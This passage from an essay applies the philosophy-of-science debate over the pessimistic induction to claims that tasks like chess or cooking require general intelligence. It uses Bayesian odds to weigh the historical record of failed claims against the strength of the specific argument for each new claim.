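Magnus and Callender argue that even a perfectly random sample of past theories would not settle how likely present theories are to be true. They imagine pouring half the balls from one urn into another and drawing only from the second. The draws are evidence about the balls left behind only if both urns have the same mix of colours. Realists and their opponents disagree about the corresponding assumption, that past and present theories are equally likely to be true.

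One reason for a difference is that scientists work differently now. Roush (2010), in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, argues that our predecessors' failures threaten our confidence only if they are relevant to our own reliability, and that a change of methods makes them irrelevant. Mizrahi cites Ludwig Fahrbach's calculation that all the theories on Laudan's list were abandoned more than a century ago, during the first 5% of all scientific work ever done.

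Both the machines tested against AI-completeness claims and the people judging those machines have changed. General-purpose models now do many tasks that once needed specialised programs. Claims could now fail faster, because the models can do more, or more slowly, because scorers may decide that a machine able to do so much is generally intelligent. We can't predict which effect will be larger from the rate at which claims failed against specialised programs.

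The change in how people judge tasks is easier to assess. Hofstadter had no strong chess program to study in 1979, so he reasoned from what he thought a great player's mind must be like. A roboticist in 2026 can test the best available robots in twenty kitchens and see what goes wrong. If she bases her claim about cooking on those tests, Hofstadter's mistake is weak evidence against it. If she argues only that cooking takes real understanding, she is reasoning much like Hofstadter, and his mistake counts for more.

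Ruhmkorff similarly thinks that inductions from past failure work best when they cover a single method over a short period. His example is a study by John Ioannidis of highly cited medical research from 1990 to 2003. Later research tested most of the findings, and 41% of those tested were either contradicted or found to have an effect less than half as large as first reported. Citations showed which findings people had taken seriously, and medical methods changed little in those years. The result gives doctors a reason to distrust the first impressive trial of a new treatment, but not the germ theory of disease. A similar study of AI-completeness claims would group them by the reasoning behind them.

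### What a one-sided list can still prove

Some AI-completeness claims can be refuted without a base rate. "Only a generally intelligent machine could beat the world chess champion" is a claim about every possible machine, so a single exception, such as Deep Blue, refutes it. This holds even if people remember Deep Blue because it won and have forgotten a hundred claims that still stand. But the exception has to be clear. Deep Blue plainly wasn't generally intelligent, while people might disagree about a language model that translates novels.

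Laudan uses the same distinction in his argument about science, noting that isolated exceptions refute the claim that theories of a certain kind *always* succeed, but not the claim that they *usually* do. Chess therefore shows that experts can be wrong about which tasks need general intelligence, but it doesn't refute the claim that they are usually right.

A one-sided list can also discredit a way of reasoning. A common argument for AI-completeness is that people need understanding to do a task, so a machine would need it too. This argument depends on an unstated premise that there is no other way to do the task. Deep Blue and AlphaGo each succeeded in another way. Anyone who now uses the argument about cooking has to explain why cooking has no such shortcut, even if the argument had been right about a thousand other tasks, because those successes would not show that cooking can't be done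 another way.

Automated tasks can also help to measure how weak the argument is. Suppose someone takes 50 tasks that narrow machines have done, from a source that did not choose them for their fame, and finds that the argument from understanding would have sounded plausible for 40 of them. It was then available for 80% of tasks that did not need general intelligence. Even if it is available for every task that does, hearing it should multiply the odds that a task needs general intelligence by at most

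1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance should raise that to no more than 56%. If the argument had been plausible for only 5 of the 50 tasks, it could multiply the odds by up to 10 and raise her estimate to 91%.

This calculation uses only the rate at which the argument misleads people about tasks that don't need general intelligence, so nobody has to count the open claims. The tally would be a poor source for that rate, since it includes a task only if somebody made an argument about it. A list of everything a large company has automated would be better. It would still leave out tasks that don't need general intelligence but that nobody has automated yet, and the argument might mislead people about those more or less often.

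### Judging each claim on its own argument

Some people would ignore the record altogether. Magnus and Callender call arguments about all or most scientific theories "wholesale" and arguments about particular things, such as atoms or neutrinos, "retail". They think wholesale arguments should be abandoned, because such an argument is unnecessary if we can find out independently how many of our theories are true, and circular if we can't.

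Retail arguments have a better history. Jean Perrin's experiments on the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, along with Einstein's theory of why the particles jitter, persuaded physicists who had doubted that atoms existed. Those physicists did not rely on how often theories about atoms turn out to be true. Magnus and Callender don't object to statistics as such. When physicists discovered the W particle, they had to know how often other events would produce the same traces, but they could work that out from separate, well-tested theories.

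On this view, someone can assess the claim about dinner without a list of past claims. She should set chess aside and look at why robots fail in kitchens. If they fail because they can't grip a wet pan, the failure supports a claim about hands but is weak evidence about intelligence. If they can grip everything but don't know what to do when the recipe calls for an oven and there isn't one, the claim looks stronger. She should also ask whether the builders could get around the difficulty, for example by training the robot on thousands of kitchens or having it choose only recipes that suit the equipment.

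This approach has a weakness, because Hofstadter also judged chess on its own argument and was wrong. A referee raised a general form of this objection with Magnus and Callender, saying that every retail argument relies on assumptions about what good evidence looks like, and that one can ask how often those assumptions hold. They answered that whatever good retail arguments have in common may be too complicated to be useful. That may be right about physics, but the argument from understanding is simple and easy to recognise, and people have made it about many different tasks.

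With Bayes' theorem, the record gives the starting odds that a new claim is true, and the specific argument for the claim multiplies those odds. The table uses the three estimates from the 20 claims and the mistaken 93% that comes from treating a list of fallen claims as complete. The weak argument multiplies the odds by 1.25 and the strong one by 10.

| How one reads the record | Chance that the claim is false, from the record alone | Chance that it is true after a weak argument | Chance that it is true after a strong argument |
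|---|---|---|---|
| Only fallen claims could be listed | 50% | 56% | 91% |
| Complete list, correlated claims | 55% | 51% | 89% |
| Complete list, independent claims | 59% | 46% | 87% |
| List of fallen claims taken as complete | 93% | 9% | 43% |

In the first three rows, the choice of reading changes the answer by at most 10 percentage points, while the strength of the argument changes it by 35 to 41. Someone who believes the record is this thin should spend most of her time on the argument. Someone who takes the tally at face value will think the claim is probably false even after hearing a strong argument for it. Neither of them should count the same failure twice, for example by using chess both to mark down the argument from understanding and to lower the starting odds.

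The multiplier is the hardest part to estimate, because people tend to overrate arguments for what they already believe. In 1979, Hofstadter would presumably have given a high multiplier to his own argument about chess. It is safer to have people rate the argument without knowing which task it concerns, alongside arguments about tasks that narrow machines have already done. If the raters find those arguments just as convincing, the multiplier for the argument about dinner should be close to 1.
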